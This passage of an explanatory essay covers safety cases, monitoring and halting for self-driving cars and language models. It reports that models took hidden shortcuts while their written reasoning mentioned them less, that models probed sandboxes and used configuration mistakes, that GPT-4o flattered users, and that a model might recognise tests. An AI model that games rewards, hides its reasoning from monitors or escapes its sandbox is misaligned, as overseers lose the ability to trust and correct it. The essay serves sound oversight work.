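A regulator could accept the mathematics but reject the conclusion, because the assumptions are hard to meet. A shared outage breaks the assumption that trips are independent, and a system that holds off misbehaving until it has more freedom breaks the assumption that every trip carries the same risk. A single mishap also invalidates the argument, since it proves that the system has a fault. Abandoning the argument after one mishap is sensible in the first 100,000 kilometers, but a large fleet of acceptably safe cars will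 eventually have accidents. Bishop and colleagues consider the method suitable for the whole life of simple machines in closed environments, such as trucks in a mine, but only for the early period of ordinary road cars. The method suits language models less well, because developers replace them often and have little basis for believing that any version is free of faults.

### Safety cases

Developers use a safety case to set out the reasons for their starting confidence. UL 4600, an American safety standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case in which the developer makes claims, gives an argument for each, and attaches the evidence. The standard sets no required mileage or pass mark.

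One claim might be that a car that has stopped for a school bus stays stopped until the bus turns off its red lights. The argument would cover how the software recognizes the bus and what could make the car drive on, and the evidence would include simulations and tests with real buses.

According to Bishop and colleagues, the developer updates a UL 4600 safety case with feedback from operation. For the school-bus claim, the developer could track illegal passes per 1,000 encounters. A rise would mean part of the argument was wrong, so the developer would have to correct the argument as well as the software. Zhao and colleagues caution against basing safety claims on the trend in how often human drivers take over.

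The most damaging criticism of safety cases is that a small doubt about the argument can outweigh the number it supports. Strigini (2025) gives an example in which a safety case claims a risk of one in 10 million per mission. If there is a 10 percent chance that the argument is wrong and the true risk is one in 100, the overall risk is:

0.9 × 0.0000001 + 0.1 × 0.01 ≈ 0.001

The risk is then one in 1,000, which is 10,000 times the claimed risk. For it to be only twice what was claimed, the chance of a mistaken argument would have to be about one in 100,000. Such mistakes happen even after costly checks. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, cite the Boeing 737 MAX airliner and the Fukushima nuclear plant as examples.

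Strigini replies that operation without surprises, under strict monitoring, gradually reduces the doubt, and that a safety case often contains evidence for a weaker backup claim that would hold even if the main one failed. If the backup claim limits the risk to one in 10,000, the overall risk in the example falls to about one in 100,000.

This is a good answer if separate evidence shows that the backup works. Zhao and colleagues suggest a simple subsystem that only brings the car to a safe stop. It needn't use machine learning, so engineers could verify it by conventional methods. But the 2022 bootstrapping paper warns that some dangerous traffic situations are too subtle for a simple monitor to detect, and that engineers can't judge how well a monitor works separately from the particular car it protects.

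Language-model developers have begun to write similar documents. Anthropic (2025) organized a pilot risk report around claims, including one that its models lacked consistent dangerous goals, and asked whether deception could distort the evidence. If two claims both rely on the model's behavior in tests, they would fail together if the model recognized the tests. A limit on what the model can reach, such as running it on a computer with no network connection, is a better backup because it doesn't depend on how the model behaves.

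### What monitoring can observe

Monitoring shortens the delay in the exposure formula, and can reduce it to zero when it blocks an action before it takes effect. Before Claude models broke into real companies' systems, Anthropic watched some high-risk tests in real time, but generally it ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterward. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on August 31, describes what the company changed:

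- An automatic classifier watches for a model that aggressively probes its test environment, tries to leave it, or unexpectedly gets internet access. It blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.
- Anthropic asked outside testers to monitor each run continuously, and to end it if the model goes beyond the scope of the exercise.
- Testers should phrase limits as instructions, such as telling the model not to use the internet, instead of telling it that there is no internet access.
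- They should also confirm that each task has a solution.

Anthropic paused its cybersecurity tests while it put these measures in place, and paused riskier training tasks for several weeks.

The move from sampling to blocking matters a great deal for rare events. If a model does something harmful in one of every 10,000 runs and a reviewer reads a random 1 percent of transcripts, the reviewer will miss about 100 harmful runs on average before seeing one. A monitor that checked every run and blocked 90 percent of harmful actions would let through about 10 of those 100. Anthropic's post gives no catch rate for its classifier, so outsiders can't tell how close it comes to 90 percent.

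Rare events also make most alarms false. If the same monitor wrongly stops 0.1 percent of harmless runs, in 10,000 runs it will stop about ten harmless ones and, on average, 0.9 harmful ones. People then have to sort the real alarms from the false ones. Anthropic found that its reviewers had wrongly dismissed some warnings about flawed training tasks, so those tasks stayed in use longer than they should have. It is tightening the criteria for dismissal.

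A monitor can observe a model's commands, network connections and written reasoning. It also needs access to the model's assignment, because an attack on the permitted target and an attack on any other target may use identical commands. It can't observe consequences that never reach its records, such as harm to a patient who follows bad advice at home. If it examines one run at a time, it will miss harm that comes from hundreds of agents each doing something ordinary.

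Anthropic searched transcripts of its recent internal tests and found no case in which a model had broken out of its sandbox. It did find several configuration mistakes that models had used, but none had led to a breach of an outside system. Finding such mistakes before they cause harm is probably the most useful thing retrospective review can do.

### When written reasoning stops being informative

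Monitors often rely on a model's written reasoning because it can reveal a plan before the model acts. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports research suggesting that monitoring can fail when that reasoning is the main clue.

Google found an example in its own training records, which it disclosed in October 2026 alongside Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. In a small training run that was not part of any released model, a penalty for taking shortcuts had wrongly applied to the model's written reasoning as well. A shortcut here means earning a high score without properly doing the task. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026):

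| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Words about shortcuts in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Signs of shortcuts in the solutions | Up 26% |
| Share of shortcuts taken without mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

A monitor that counted mentions would have shown a large improvement while the behavior got worse. If shortcuts increased at the same rate as the signs of them, there were 126 shortcuts at the end for every 100 at the start, and the number that went unmentioned rose from about 11 to 46.

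In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the training process, mentions stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the decline. But this is one small run and one comparison, so the size of the effect could be quite different in a large model.

Like Google, Anthropic has made this kind of mistake. It found that it had accidentally trained on the model's reasoning in a fraction of its training runs, and traced the problem to several configuration errors. In April 2026, it froze changes to its training tasks for about a month while it rebuilt the system, partly to make such accidents less likely.

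Developers can keep a model's reasoning out of the reward and still read it, but they should also check results directly. If a coding agent reports that all tests pass, a monitor can rerun the original tests, regardless of what the agent wrote.

### Who can order a halt

The delay before a halt includes the time it takes to notice a problem, decide to stop, and put the decision into effect. For GPT-4o's flattery, these steps took OpenAI about four days in total.

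| Who can act | What they can stop | How long it took in one case |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic monitor | One action or task | Anthropic's classifier acts before the command runs |
| The company's engineers or managers | A fleet or a model | Waymo suspended its San Francisco service 55 minutes after requests for help surged in the blackout |
| Regulator | Permission to operate | California banned Waymo's driverless cars from freeways about six weeks after that autumn's first closed-lane entry |

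A regulator is usually the slowest to stop a deployment because it depends on reports from others, but it can act when the company doesn't want to. Inside a company, the right to advise against a deployment is much weaker than the right to stop it. *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* cites the 1986 launch of the space shuttle Challenger, when engineers could advise against launching but had no veto, and the people who decided were under political pressure.

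The person on duty should therefore be able to order a halt without waiting for a meeting. At one failure a day, waiting from Friday evening to Monday morning allows two or three more failures. A company can make this easier by deciding in advance how many incidents, or what kind, trigger a halt and who may restart the service. An unnecessary halt has drawbacks too, especially if people depend on the service, so the company can set a lower trigger for a partial restriction than for a full stop.

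### Stopping safely

Switching a system off can itself be dangerous. A car that stops in a freeway lane may cause a crash, a risk that passengers stranded on Wuhan's ring roads faced. An agent that stops after moving 4,000 of 10,000 customer records leaves two incomplete databases. Switching off an AI that renews prescriptions may leave patients without medicine.

Each system therefore needs a safe state it can reach from any point in its operation. For the car, that might be the roadside or the next exit. For the agent, it might mean finishing the current record or restoring a copy made before the move began. For the prescription service, it means passing waiting requests to clinicians, who need enough time to handle them.

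The means of stopping also has to work when the main system fails. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a design with a "doer" that drives, a "checker" that can block the doer's commands, and a fallback that takes over. The fallback is most useful if it has its own sensors and power, because otherwise one fault could disable both it and the doer.

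How quickly to stop depends on the fault. If a self-driving car misreads rare road signs, the company can stop accepting new trips and let current passengers finish theirs. If its brakes may fail, the car should pull over at once, because every extra mile adds risk.

Stopping a whole fleet takes people as well as software. Twenty crews that can each remove two cars an hour would need 25 hours to clear 1,000 stranded cars. If 96 percent of the cars can pull off the road on their own, the crews can clear the other 40 in an hour. A developer can measure that percentage before expanding by ordering a practice halt on a quiet night and counting the cars that fail to pull off.
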